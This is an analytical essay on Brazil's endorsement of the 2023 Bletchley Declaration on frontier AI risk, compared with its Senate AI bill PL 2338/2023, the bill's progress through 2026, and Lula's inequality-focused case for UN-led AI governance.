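# Brazil's signature of the Bletchley Declaration while drafting its own AI law

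## What Brazil agreed to at Bletchley Park

Brazil, 27 other countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks and promise of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), at a summit in England on 1 November 2023. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government was then in its first year, and a general AI law, bill PL 2338/2023, was before Brazil's Senate. The Declaration centres on a small class of very capable models and the damage they might do, whereas the bill regulates AI mainly by how people use it and whom it affects. Lula's government has also argued abroad that AI governance is primarily a matter of inequality between countries. Whether these positions are compatible depends a good deal on how much the Declaration committed countries to, which was less than that week's headlines suggested.

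### A summit about the frontier

The British government under Rishi Sunak called and hosted the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. About 150 people attended from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the hosts' reasoning, which was that better chips and more computing power were advancing AI at unprecedented speed, that a considerably more powerful generation of models was due the following year, and that participants saw only a narrow window for action. Of the five objectives the UK had published in September, three were explicitly about "frontier AI", a fourth was about safety research, and only the last was about using AI for good around the world.

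The Declaration uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, which in November 2023 were GPT-4 and its equivalents. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The definition also covers narrower systems of comparable power whose capabilities could cause harm. It depends on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it or for what, so a bank's credit-scoring program would normally fall outside it even if the program treated loan applicants badly.

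Not everyone at the summit shared the hosts' emphasis. The session chairs summarised the first day's discussions in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Participants in the session on loss of control over AI concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out for future models. Participants in another session, led by the Dutch politician and Stanford fellow Marietje Schaake, discussed harms already under way and called the societal risks of existing models "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The hosts' own summary records a range of views on which risks should come first, and adds that work on one kind does not exclude work on the other.

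### What the countries resolved to do

The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) runs to about two pages and first mentions frontier AI in the fourth paragraph. Before that, the countries note that AI is already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice. They list human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the issues that need attention, and call all of them "critically important". A Brazilian official concerned mainly with algorithmic discrimination could have signed those paragraphs without hesitation.

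The Bletchley Declaration then turns to the risks of frontier AI. The countries say that people may misuse the models on purpose, or that the models may fail to do what people intend. They are most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they warn of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". By joining, Brazil accepted that description of the danger. This is probably the most substantive thing it did at Bletchley, since the practical commitments that follow are loose.

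Under the first undertaking, countries are to identify AI safety risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and maintain that understanding as models improve. The text does not require governments to report, follow a timetable, or accept any particular finding.

The second concerns national policy. Countries will build "respective risk-based policies", and they recognise that their approaches may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Risk-based regulation means rules that grow stricter with the harm an AI system could do, up to prohibition. The Declaration is vaguer than the laws with defined tiers that the phrase usually brings to mind. An earlier passage mentions that a country could sort AI risks into classes and categories, where appropriate, and advises governments to consider an approach that is proportionate and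 favourable to innovation. These terms allow a country to pass a statute like the one before the Brazilian Senate or to pass none at all, so the Declaration is not an argument for or against the bill.

In the remaining two undertakings, the countries resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next full one. In *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*, the Brazilian-Arab news agency ANBA counts the later New Delhi summit as the fourth meeting of the "Bletchley Process".

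Most of the declaration's expectations fall on the companies and others that develop frontier AI. It gives them "a particularly strong responsibility" for the technology's safety, through testing and evaluation, and the signatory countries encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. None of the developers that took part in the summit's session on testing was Brazilian. Brazil was largely endorsing expectations of firms in other countries, so signing committed it to little. Brazil also had a reason to want such a declaration, because models built in California reach Brazilian users with or without Brazil's involvement.

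Midway through the declaration, in the passage closest to Brazil's own diplomatic language, the countries note the importance of "bridging the digital divide" and welcome "development-orientated approaches" that might help poorer states build their own AI capacity. On a generous reading, the inequality argument had a place in the Bletchley text from the start. But the countries only welcome these approaches, without attaching money or an institution, and their two-point agenda for work on frontier risk does not mention development. The talks went further than the text. According to the UK government, participants raised the position of developing countries that lack the means to build AI but will still feel its effects, and discussed the harm from training AI on biased data. At the summit, the UK and its partners announced £80 million for AI and development work with institutions across Africa.

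### "Signed", "endorsed" or "represented"

The Declaration placed no legal obligations on Brazil or the other countries that agreed to it. It has no clause on ratification or entry into force, no supervisory body and no penalty for ignoring it. It uses the language of a communiqué, in which the countries "affirm", "recognise", "welcome", "encourage" and, at the strongest, "resolve".

Brazil is commonly said to have "signed" the Bletchley Declaration, which does no harm as long as the word means only that its government let its name stand under the text. The official text is followed by a list headed "The countries represented were", with no signatures or names of persons. The UK government's press release of 1 November, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), included Brazil among the countries "endorsing" the Declaration, but also quoted the technology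 secretary, Michelle Donelan, describing an agreement "signed by attendees". A week later ministers told the House of Commons that 28 governments had signed (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The Australian Government used the same verb. The Reuters reporters James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, wrote more carefully that Britain had "agreed" the text with the others; the word "sign" comes from the headline a human-rights website gave their story.

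On 2 November, the summit's second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing the next generation of models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. A more consequential error appears in a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, which praised the UK for bringing China, Brazil, India and Indonesia into a joint commitment on testing before deployment. None of those four countries is on the list. The listed governments planned to invest in public testing capacity and share results with one another. For countries outside the group, the statement expresses an intention to support "developing country partners" in building their own capacity, as appropriate.

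Brazil signed the broad statement of concern but did not join the one arrangement at Bletchley that dealt with actual models. The published papers do not show whether the UK left Brazil out or Brazil chose not to take part. The statement on that arrangement refers to governments and the AI developers "within their countries", which suggests that countries were chosen for their AI industries, though Australia's inclusion does not fit that well.

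### Who went, and what Brazilians read about it

No record naming Brazil's delegate has been found. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees from the eve of the meeting, includes Brazil among the governments but names no individuals for any country. The roundtable summaries name their chairs, none of them Brazilian, and attribute no remarks to any delegation. The UK's press release includes statements from France and South Korea but none from Brazil. No statement on the summit has been found from Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (Itamaraty) or its embassy in London. It is therefore unknown what, if anything, Brazil's representative argued at the summit.

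Other governments said more about their attendance. The Irish government announced its minister's trip in *Minister Calleary to attend AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park* (2023). The Canadian government's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023) described the two-day visit of its innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, who also chaired a session. Ukraine, though at war, publicised its deputy minister's attendance in the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety* (2023).

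*Informe de Política Exterior Brasileira Nº 785* (Ferreira, Caldeira and colleagues, 2023), a university project's weekly digest of Itamaraty's press notes and two national newspapers, shows that Brazil's foreign policy that week was mostly about Gaza. The foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, spoke in New York on 30 October as Brazil's presidency of the UN Security Council was ending. On 2 November, the summit's second day, he spoke by phone with his Egyptian counterpart about 34 people whom Brazil wanted to bring out of Gaza, and Itamaraty issued no press notes that day. The crisis may explain some of the silence about Bletchley, but it does not show how much thought the government had given the Declaration beforehand.

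*Folha de S. Paulo*, one of Brazil's largest dailies, covered the Declaration in its technology section on 1 November and in its business pages the next day. According to Ferreira and colleagues' summary, *Folha* reported that Brazil had signed the first international agreement on AI, that the agreement required countries to work together towards a common approach to oversight, and that Brazil and Chile were the only Latin American signatories.

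The last point is right. Chile was missing from the list of confirmed attendees on 31 October, so on the eve of the summit Brazil was the only Latin American government on it, which suggests something about its standing with the hosts. The other two points overstate what the declaration did. Governments had already agreed on AI in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and in the principles that the G20, of which Brazil is a member, drew from a 2019 OECD recommendation. The UK claimed a first agreement on frontier AI specifically. The countries also did not promise a common approach to oversight, since they wrote of "respective" policies and expected them to differ. Brazil had not accepted an international regime on AI that its own legislators would now have to fit into, though a reader of the Brazilian press could easily have thought it had.

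The list of confirmed attendees includes no Brazilian university, company or civil-society group. The University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) welcomed the presence of governments from the Global South, naming Brazil first. It judged those countries' representation outside government "middling at best", with European and American participants making up most of the rest.

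### A seat on the expert panel

One concrete result for Brazil was a request, made to all the participating countries, to nominate a representative to an advisory panel. The panel would advise on a report on the state of the science of frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which the countries backed at the summit. The request appears in the chairs' summary of the second day's sessions, also in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

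Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) invited André Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho to join the panel for the International AI Safety Report, according to Jornal da USP's *USP professor participates in international report on safety in artificial intelligence* (2025). Carvalho is dean of the Institute of Mathematics and Computer Sciences of the University of São Paulo (USP) at São Carlos. The work began in 2024. Panel members met regularly, read successive drafts and proposed changes, while a separate committee of editors settled the final wording. The report came out on 29 January 2025, with contributions from about a hundred experts from 30 countries. Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco served as a senior adviser, and she and Carvalho were the only Brazilians involved.

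This shows only modest state commitment. The report makes no policy recommendations, its authors worked independently of governments and industry, and naming one professor took MCTI very little effort. Still, the report carried out the Declaration's first undertaking, to build a shared understanding of risks, in the form the countries had envisaged, and the nomination gave a Brazilian scientist regular access to drafts of a report that other governments would read.

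By 2025 the subject had also widened a little. The report covers general-purpose AI, and it deals with jobs, privacy, unequal access to AI and the concentration of development in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Carvalho raised both kinds of concern. He compared AI risk to a virus, which spreads quickly from any country that neglects prevention, and he warned in the same interview that Brazil could open a new professional divide at home unless it invested heavily in education. He was wary of detailed regulation because he thought any AI law may soon be out of date, and he preferred a flexible model that can keep up with the technology.

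## The Senate bill when Brazil signed, and what became of it

The bill before Brazil's Senate on 1 November 2023 was the kind of detailed regulation Carvalho distrusted. It had 45 articles, gave rights to people affected by AI systems, and allowed a regulator to fine companies or suspend their systems. Lula's government agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but did not write the bill, which a senator from the main opposition party was steering through committee.

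### Where the bill came from

In February 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a commission of 18 jurists to draft a replacement for three earlier AI bills. One had already passed the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, but it had only ten articles and consisted mostly of principles. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member responsible for the draft. The commission heard more than seventy experts, received 102 written submissions and had Senate staff study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries.

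It delivered its draft on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing probably explains why the draft has very little on general-purpose models.

Pacheco introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. *Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), a memo by the Brazilian law firm Campos Thomaz, described it as largely inspired by European legislation, although the EU's AI Act was still a draft at the time. In August the Senate created a temporary committee to examine all the pending AI bills together, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur.

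The executive was more involved in this work than the division of powers suggests. Estela Aranha, one of the 18 jurists, had since become special adviser on digital rights at the Ministry of Justice, and she spoke to the committee in that role on 26 October 2023. The official record of proceedings, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, also lists two hearings on 31 October, one on elections and the spread of information and the other on cybercrime. Government officials spoke at both. The countries that met at Bletchley Park the following day were also worried about both subjects.

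On 1 November the committee held a hearing on AI in industry, farming, finance, public administration and the courts, and then returned the bill to Gomes. The entries for those days do not mention the summit. Gomes submitted a report seven months later.

### What the original text required

Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, described the bill as both risk-based and rights-based. The bill required suppliers to assess the risk of any AI system before putting it on the market. The risk level depended mainly on the system's purpose.

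The bill banned outright the use of AI to manipulate people subliminally into harming themselves, or to exploit the weaknesses of groups such as children for the same end. It also banned public authorities from giving citizens a universal social score that unfairly decided their access to services. Police could use continuous remote biometric identification in public places only for a short list of purposes, and only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it.

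The bill's next tier, below the bans, covered fourteen high-risk purposes, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, criminal investigation and the safety of water and power networks. The future regulator could add to the list, using criteria such as the number of people affected and whether the harm was reversible. It first had to hold a public consultation and study the likely effects.

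The bill gave people affected by any AI system the right to know in advance that they were dealing with one, and the right not to suffer discrimination. They could ask for a free explanation of a decision, due within fifteen days, or thirty in complex cases. If the decision had legal effects or significantly affected their interests, they could contest it and ask a human to review it. Where a decision could endanger life or do irreversible damage, a human had to make the final choice.

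Most duties fell on the suppliers that develop AI systems and the operators that use them professionally. Both needed internal rules on transparency, data and security. For high-risk systems, they also had to keep technical documentation and automatic logs, test for accuracy and robustness, check their data for bias, and make sure a human supervisor could stop the system. An independent team had to study the system's foreseeable harms and the measures against them (an algorithmic impact assessment) and publish its conclusions.

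Liability also depended on the level of risk. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would pay for damage in proportion to their part in it, whether or not they were at fault. For other systems, the court would presume fault, and the company would have to prove otherwise. The executive would choose the regulator, which could impose fines of up to 2% of a company's Brazilian turnover, capped at 50 million reais per infringement.

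### The bill beside the Declaration

| | Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | The bill as introduced (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Very capable general-purpose models, through misuse or failure | Particular uses of AI, and harm to the people affected |
| Developers | Have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | Must assess, document and test high-risk systems |
| Companies that use AI | No specific expectations | Share most of the developers' duties |
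| Individuals | Rights, fairness and privacy appear as issues to address | Can demand explanations, contest decisions and seek human review |
| Liability | No provision | Strict for high-risk systems, presumed fault for the rest |
| Enforcement | None | A federal regulator with powers to fine and suspend |
| Work with other countries | Shared research on risks, and further summits | Cooperation between the regulator and its foreign counterparts |

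The bill and the Declaration had one idea in common beyond the general principle of proportionate rules. The bill's principles included preventing "systemic risks" from intentional or unintentional uses of AI and from unforeseen effects. Six months later, the Declaration used very similar language to warn of harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". The bill covered large-scale misuse in its principles but imposed no specific duty to address it.

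If a Brazilian retailer had bought a tool to rank job applicants, the bill would have classed it as high-risk because its purpose was hiring. The supplier and the retailer would both have had to check the data for bias before anyone applied. If the tool used postcodes and gave low scores to people from certain neighbourhoods, most of whom were Black, the bill would have prohibited this as indirect discrimination unless the company could show a reasonable and legitimate justification. A rejected applicant could have demanded an explanation and a human review, and could have sued without proving that anyone was careless, while the regulator could have suspended the tool.

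The Declaration mentions employment and bias, and a government could cite those passages to support a law against such tools. But the Declaration would not help the applicant directly. A ranking program is not a frontier model, and even if the supplier had built it on one, the expectations the Declaration sets for developers concern dangerous capabilities.

Suppose a Californian company offers a general-purpose model in Brazil, and a criminal uses it to find weaknesses in a hospital's network and write the code to attack them. This kind of misuse is one of the Declaration's main concerns. The developer should have tested the model for such abilities, but the Declaration did not oblige it to.

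The original bill had one sentence on general-purpose systems. It required their suppliers to include the "purposes or applications indicated" in the preliminary assessment, with reference to the high-risk list. That works for a model sold as a hiring assistant but does not work well for one sold for general use, because no supplier would indicate helping with a cyberattack as a purpose. The developer of a general-use model would probably have had only the general duties, including information security, which protects the system itself more than the people it might be used against.

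The bill would have given the hospital some help after the attack. The developer might have had to report a serious incident, and the court would have presumed it at fault. Its obvious defence would have been that the attacker alone caused the damage, since the bill excused companies when a third party was solely responsible for the harm. The regulator could have responded by adding such models to the high-risk list, which is the best argument that the first text was adequate. But the list consisted of uses, so the regulator would have had to stretch it to cover a model's abilities.

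Nothing in the bill contradicted the Declaration, but the bill as it stood that day would have given the government few ways to prevent the danger that Brazil had just described as potentially catastrophic.

### What the 2024 report added

Senator Marcos Pontes, a former science minister, proposed a complete alternative text on 28 November 2023, and five more amendments had followed by late April 2024. According to Gomes's summaries, none of the six dealt specifically with general-purpose models. Gomes's report of 7 June 2024 did deal with them.

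Gomes (2024), in *Parecer*, defined a general-purpose system by its training on large-scale data and its ability to do many different tasks, including ones for which nobody had specifically built it. Before releasing a general-purpose model, its developer would have to:

- show through testing, with independent experts, that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity and the democratic process;
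- document the risks that it could not remove;
- design the model for appropriate levels of predictability, security and cybersecurity, and have these evaluated;
- give companies building on the model the documentation they needed to meet their own obligations.

The rules also covered open-source models. Developers that offered a model as an online service had to keep working with the businesses using it to reduce risks. The rules had no capability threshold like the Declaration's, so a modest Brazilian language model started with the same obligations as the most advanced American one, although the regulator could simplify them according to risk.

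In the hospital case, the Californian developer would now have had to test its model before release. But the text was not written with that attack in mind. The risks it listed for testing were mostly to rights, the environment and public debate, and its cybersecurity clause concerned the model's own design. A court could have interpreted "fundamental rights" to include the patients' safety, but the developer could have argued that it had met the stated requirements without checking whether the model helped attackers. The text also mentioned cybersecurity elsewhere, as an example of the "systemic" harm that could justify adding a system to the high-risk list.

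Gomes did not mention Bletchley in his reasoning. He described the general-purpose rules as an innovation to align the bill more closely with "the international context", a phrase vague enough to include the summit. But the wording of the rules suggests a European source. Gomes's list closely follows the European Parliament's amendments to the EU's AI Act on what it called foundation models, down to an unusual sequence of qualities: performance, predictability, interpretability and corrigibility. Parliament adopted those amendments in June 2023, more than four months before the summit. The Declaration may have made such rules seem more urgent in Brasília, but the report contains no evidence of this.

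The same report reduced some protections in the hiring case. Recruitment remained on the high-risk list, and applicants kept their rights to an explanation and review. But companies could now refuse human review if it required disproportionate effort, provided they offered another way to reconsider the decision. The report also dropped the automatic rule of strict liability. Gomes preferred to rely on the general law in the Civil Code and the Consumer Protection Code, which he said had proved adequate. A judge could still take a system's high risk into account and shift the burden of proof to the company.

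His report was inconsistent on credit scoring. He rejected an amendment to take it off the high-risk list because, he said, it undeniably had serious consequences for people, but his own list had no item for it, though an item on access to essential private services might have covered it. The draft was plainly unfinished. When the committee took it up on 18 June, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024) listed 55 amendments, 49 of which he had not yet assessed.

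### Binding rules or caution

Digital-rights groups had argued for a binding law before the summit. In August 2023, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of such groups, said regulation was a "fundamental mechanism" for preventing AI from perpetuating structural discrimination. Its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) called for active responsibility from the design stage and warned that the alternative was to give official approval to "racist and colonial perspectives". Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation co-founded by Bruno Bioni, one of the 18 jurists, also favoured binding rules.

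The biased hiring tool is the strongest example for this side. A developer's voluntary promises at an international summit do not bind the retailer that uses the tool, and the applicant cannot enforce them. Legal rights also have a weakness, because many applicants will never suspect that a program treated them unfairly. The bill addressed this by requiring companies to look for bias themselves and giving a regulator power over them. Its value therefore depended heavily on a regulator that did not yet exist and whose budget the bill did not set.

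FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, argued in a 2025 study that the lack of a specific framework was creating legal uncertainty, and called for clear regulation "that promotes innovation without compromising safety and fundamental rights". Disagreement over the bill was largely about how much to require, and of whom. ABES, the software companies' association, and CNI, the national industry confederation, both sent witnesses to the Senate's hearing on risk classification on 1 July 2024. Paula Guedes spoke for Coalizão Direitos na Rede the next day.

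Industry groups also pointed to countries that were moving more cautiously, including the UK. The British example was fair, since the UK government, which hosted the summit, had decided earlier in 2023 to rely on existing regulators and general principles instead of a general AI law. Brazil also already had some relevant rules, since its 2018 data protection law allowed people to request a review of fully automated decisions.

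But the UK, though cautious about legislating, also took part in joint work on model testing, which Brazil had not joined. If Brazil had copied only the caution, it would have relied on foreign companies and governments to judge whether a model was safe for Brazilian hospitals. The comparison with the UK is a better argument for lighter duties on ordinary business software, which was probably what most Brazilian firms cared about.

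Gomes gave each side something. He promoted self-regulation and promised easier terms for small companies and startups. But he rejected an amendment that would have stopped the regulator from updating the high-risk list, because Congress could not keep pace with the technology.

### From the Senate to the Chamber

The committee approved a revised text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the committee's vote came after almost 200 amendments and a deal between the party blocs. The approved text still classified AI systems by their effect on human life and fundamental rights. Only four senators recorded their opposition in the final vote, among them Hamilton Mourão, vice-president under Jair Bolsonaro. The Senate formally sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025.

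Some of the support for the text was for provisions outside the dispute over restrictions. CGI.br, a committee of government, business, academic and civil-society members that guides internet policy in Brazil, welcomed incentives for public bodies to buy Brazilian AI systems and for companies to experiment in controlled settings.

The Chamber held twelve hearings on the bill in 2025. The executive also sent Congress a complementary bill on the supervisory system, under which a central authority would coordinate the existing regulators of each sector. Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that create or reorganise federal bodies, which is the most likely reason for a separate bill. The second bill gave the government that had signed the Bletchley Declaration a direct part in deciding who would enforce the law.

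On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, then postponed the vote on the main bill. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta said deputies were still working on the text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate. He had a practical reason to seek agreement first, because any changes by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate, where it began, and the senators could then restore their own version.

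By mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections. The trade publication Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described a regulatory vacuum for companies, though they had to comply immediately with the Superior Electoral Court's strict rules for the campaign. The court could set rules for elections before Congress passed the general law.

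On 1 October 2026, three days before the first round of voting, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. Congress was also considering narrower bills, including ones on AI in the public sector and on using AI to monitor men who had attacked women. There is no known report of a Chamber vote on PL 2338/2023 since the elections.

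## The government's case that AI governance is about inequality

While Congress worked on the bill, Lula's government was making a different argument abroad. It was less about how a bank or a hospital uses AI than about who owns the technology and who writes its rules. No single speech sets out the whole argument. Pieced together from speeches and joint statements between 2023 and 2026, it runs roughly as follows:

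1. A few companies in a few countries control the most advanced models, the data and the computing power.
2. Other countries supply data to those companies and buy the finished products.
3. If the leading countries and companies also write the rules, the rules will preserve their lead.
4. States should therefore make the rules together at the United Nations, with developing countries taking part, and countries like Brazil should put public money into AI of their own.

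The conclusion depends mainly on the prediction about who writes the rules. Someone could accept that AI is concentrated and still think a good safety standard written in Washington or London would protect Brazilians well enough.

### What Lula had said by November 2023

Lula made part of this argument before Bletchley. In Havana on 16 September 2023, he told the G77, a large bloc of developing countries, that the digital revolution and the energy transition "cannot be shaped by a handful of rich economies". If they were, he said, they would repeat the periphery's old dependence on the centre. *Speech by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva at the G77* (2023) lists AI among several innovations with "ominous side effects", and the risks he named included loss of privacy, autonomous weapons and racist bias in algorithms. He said the business model of multinational technology companies concentrated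 wealth. He hoped a planned UN digital compact would spread the benefits, and he welcomed the idea of a scientific panel on AI as long as experts from the developing world took part.

Lula had not yet accused foreign companies of taking Brazilians' data without paying for it, and his government's AI spending plan came only in 2024.

His better-known speech of that month is weaker evidence because it never mentions AI. Three days after Havana, he opened the UN General Assembly's debate and summed up the world's problems in one word, "inequality" (Lula da Silva, *Speech by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva at the opening*, 2023). The speech comes closest to AI in a line about new technologies that encourage racism and another about apps that undermine labour law. But it does contain the reasoning he later applied to AI, that institutions which reproduce inequality "are part of the problem".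 His example was the International Monetary Fund, which he said had made $160 billion of its reserve asset available to European countries and $34 billion to African ones.

On 17 November 2023, sixteen days after Brazil agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, President Lula warned developing countries that unless they made reducing inequality their ultimate goal, they would feel AI's impact on jobs "without participating in its regulation". That is the only sentence on AI in his speech to the second virtual Voice of Global South Summit (2023), which does not mention Bletchley. His government had just attended an international meeting on AI, but the Declaration regulated nothing, so he could fairly say that developing countries still had no part in regulation.

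### How the argument grew

Brazil took over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in December 2023, and President Lula made AI one of its priorities. The science minister, Luciana Santos, said that "the big challenge is reducing inequalities" (*Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva seeks to lead push*, Bloomberg report in the Buenos Aires Times, 2024). Lula's advisers told Bloomberg that he wanted to avoid a repeat of the divide over nuclear technology, in which a few countries hold an outsize advantage. In September 2024 a G20 working group approved guidelines on helping developing countries build infrastructure and AI systems.

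Later that month Lula returned to the General Assembly, and this time he spoke about AI. According to O Jacaré (2024), a Brazilian news site, he described "a true oligopoly of knowledge", with power gathering in a few people and companies based in even fewer countries. He also said that sovereignty included the right to make and enforce laws in the digital environment. This is one of the clearer links between his diplomacy and the kind of law before Congress, which would achieve little if Brazil could not enforce it on foreign companies.

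Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira made the argument at the Paris AI summit on 10 February 2025. He said that control of AI by a few actors, without checks, could have "serious consequences for democratic systems". According to the ministry's note, which O Mundo Diplomático republished, he called for developing countries to be adequately represented and for institutions such as the UN to be involved. Later that month, Lula told negotiators from BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, that AI must not become a monopoly of a few countries and companies, Brasil de Fato reported.

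The fullest version of this case came in July 2025, when BRICS leaders issued a statement on the global governance of AI under Brazil's chairmanship. They wanted the UN at the core of that governance and supported every country's right to set its own rules and develop its own technology. They also asked for easier access to AI's critical components and to research finance, and for technical standards that do not shut out smaller companies and developing economies. They called for safeguards against "exploitative data extraction" and for fair payment where AI uses copyrighted work. The statement covers only non-military AI, so it leaves out the autonomous weapons Lula had raised in Havana.

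In one passage, the BRICS leaders warned that a proliferation of governance initiatives might worsen existing inequalities and weaken the legitimacy of global rules. This can be read as a criticism of meetings like Bletchley, although the leaders named no initiative and BRICS was itself adding another text. China's signature also complicates the inequality argument, because China is one of the few countries where advanced AI is concentrated. It had its own reasons to support a statement that mostly inconvenienced American companies.

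By September 2025 the government could point to a consensus among UN members to set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. BRICS had also promised to help get a UN scientific panel on AI working. In a statement at the Dialogue's launch, published by the Ministério das Relações Exteriores, Ambassador Norberto Moretti welcomed it as a source of "much-needed legitimacy". He warned against "new forms of structural dependency" and invited other countries to endorse the BRICS text. The only funding he asked for was "innovative voluntary financing options" to build developing countries' capacity. That request was modest for a government that considers the gap so serious, but probably realistic.

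Lula made the complaint about data most directly in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) quotes him as saying that "a handful of conglomerates" was appropriating the data of citizens, companies and public bodies without an equivalent return. When few control the algorithms and infrastructure, he said, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination". The president's office used a version of that line as its headline (Planalto, *Mission to India*, 2026). The line sums up his position in 2026, but he had said nothing so pointed about AI in his speeches of September and November 2023.

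### Why the UN

The government prefers multilateral governance, in which states make rules together, usually through the UN. The main alternative is multistakeholder governance, in which companies and civil society take part alongside states. In New Delhi, Lula acknowledged other forums, including a Chinese proposal for an AI cooperation organisation and a partnership that grew out of the G7. He said, in remarks reported by ANBA, that none of them "can replace the universality of the United Nations".

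Part of the case for this is that Brazil has the same vote as the United States in the General Assembly, while AI companies have none. In a forum where the largest developers sit beside governments, a company with more computing power than most countries may have more influence than those countries. Dias cites Apar Gupta, another fellow at Tech Policy Press, who argued that the New Delhi summit gave multinational corporations "parity with sovereign governments" while excluding civil society.

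Supporters of the multistakeholder model could answer that the summit Gupta described was a poor example of it, because the model is supposed to include civil society. They could also point to Brazil, where the multistakeholder body CGI.br already guides internet policy. A UN process gives authoritarian governments a full vote and their critics much less say. The BRICS text partly meets these objections. It gives governments the "fundamental and leading role" but describes multistakeholder frameworks as complementary, so the dispute is over who has the final say.

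### The domestic half of the case

If Brazil's complaint is that it buys AI from others, it needs to say what it will build. The government's answer is the 2024 national AI plan, *IA para o Bem de Todos* ("AI for the good of all"), which has 85 actions and a budget of about 23 billion reais. *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a presentation by Valadares, a director at MCTI, breaks down the budget as follows.

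| Area | Planned spending (billions of reais) |
|---|---|
| AI in business | 13.79 |
| Infrastructure and development | 5.79 |
| Public services | 1.96 |
| Training and public education | 1.15 |
| Short-term projects in priority areas | 0.44 |
| Regulation and governance | 0.10 |

The plan includes a supercomputer among the world's five most powerful, language models in Portuguese trained on Brazilian data, and a "sovereign cloud" for government data. These projects address the complaint about dependence fairly directly. For example, a hospital that keeps patient records on a Brazilian public system would have less reason to worry about a foreign supplier's terms.

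The state will spend less than the headline figure of 23 billion reais. In New Delhi, Santos described that sum as public investment over four years, according to Udaya News' *Brazil unveils AI strategy focused on social inclusion, digital sovereignty* (2026). In Valadares's breakdown, 12.7 billion is credit, which borrowers have to repay, and about 1 billion comes from the private sector. Federal budget money and grants from the national science fund make up around 8.5 billion reais, or roughly 1.6 billion US dollars, and the budget part still needed confirmation each year.

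By mid-2025 the government had delivered or started 31% of the planned actions. An upgrade had made the Santos Dumont supercomputer the fastest in Latin America, but it ranked 107th in the world. Support for large language models in Portuguese was still pending approval of a funding plan.

The plan still includes training courses with Microsoft and Google, and work on AI processors with Spain and China. After his speech in New Delhi, Lula met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the meeting ended with a promise to "deepen the partnership". Dias sees this as a sign of the gap between rhetoric and practice. Brazil may also be working with these companies because it wants better terms and has no immediate substitute for their products. The plan is more likely to give Brazil some choice among suppliers than a frontier model of its own.

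### Dangerous models and fair access

If every country had access to advanced AI and a say in the rules, as the government asked, a model that could help a criminal attack a hospital's network would be just as dangerous, and possibly in more hands. The nuclear comparison has the same problem, since few people think the world would be safer if more countries had the bomb. The BRICS leaders encouraged open foundation models, which developers cannot recall once others have copied them. They also wanted AI systems designed to prevent misuse such as computer attacks, but did not explain how to reconcile the two aims.

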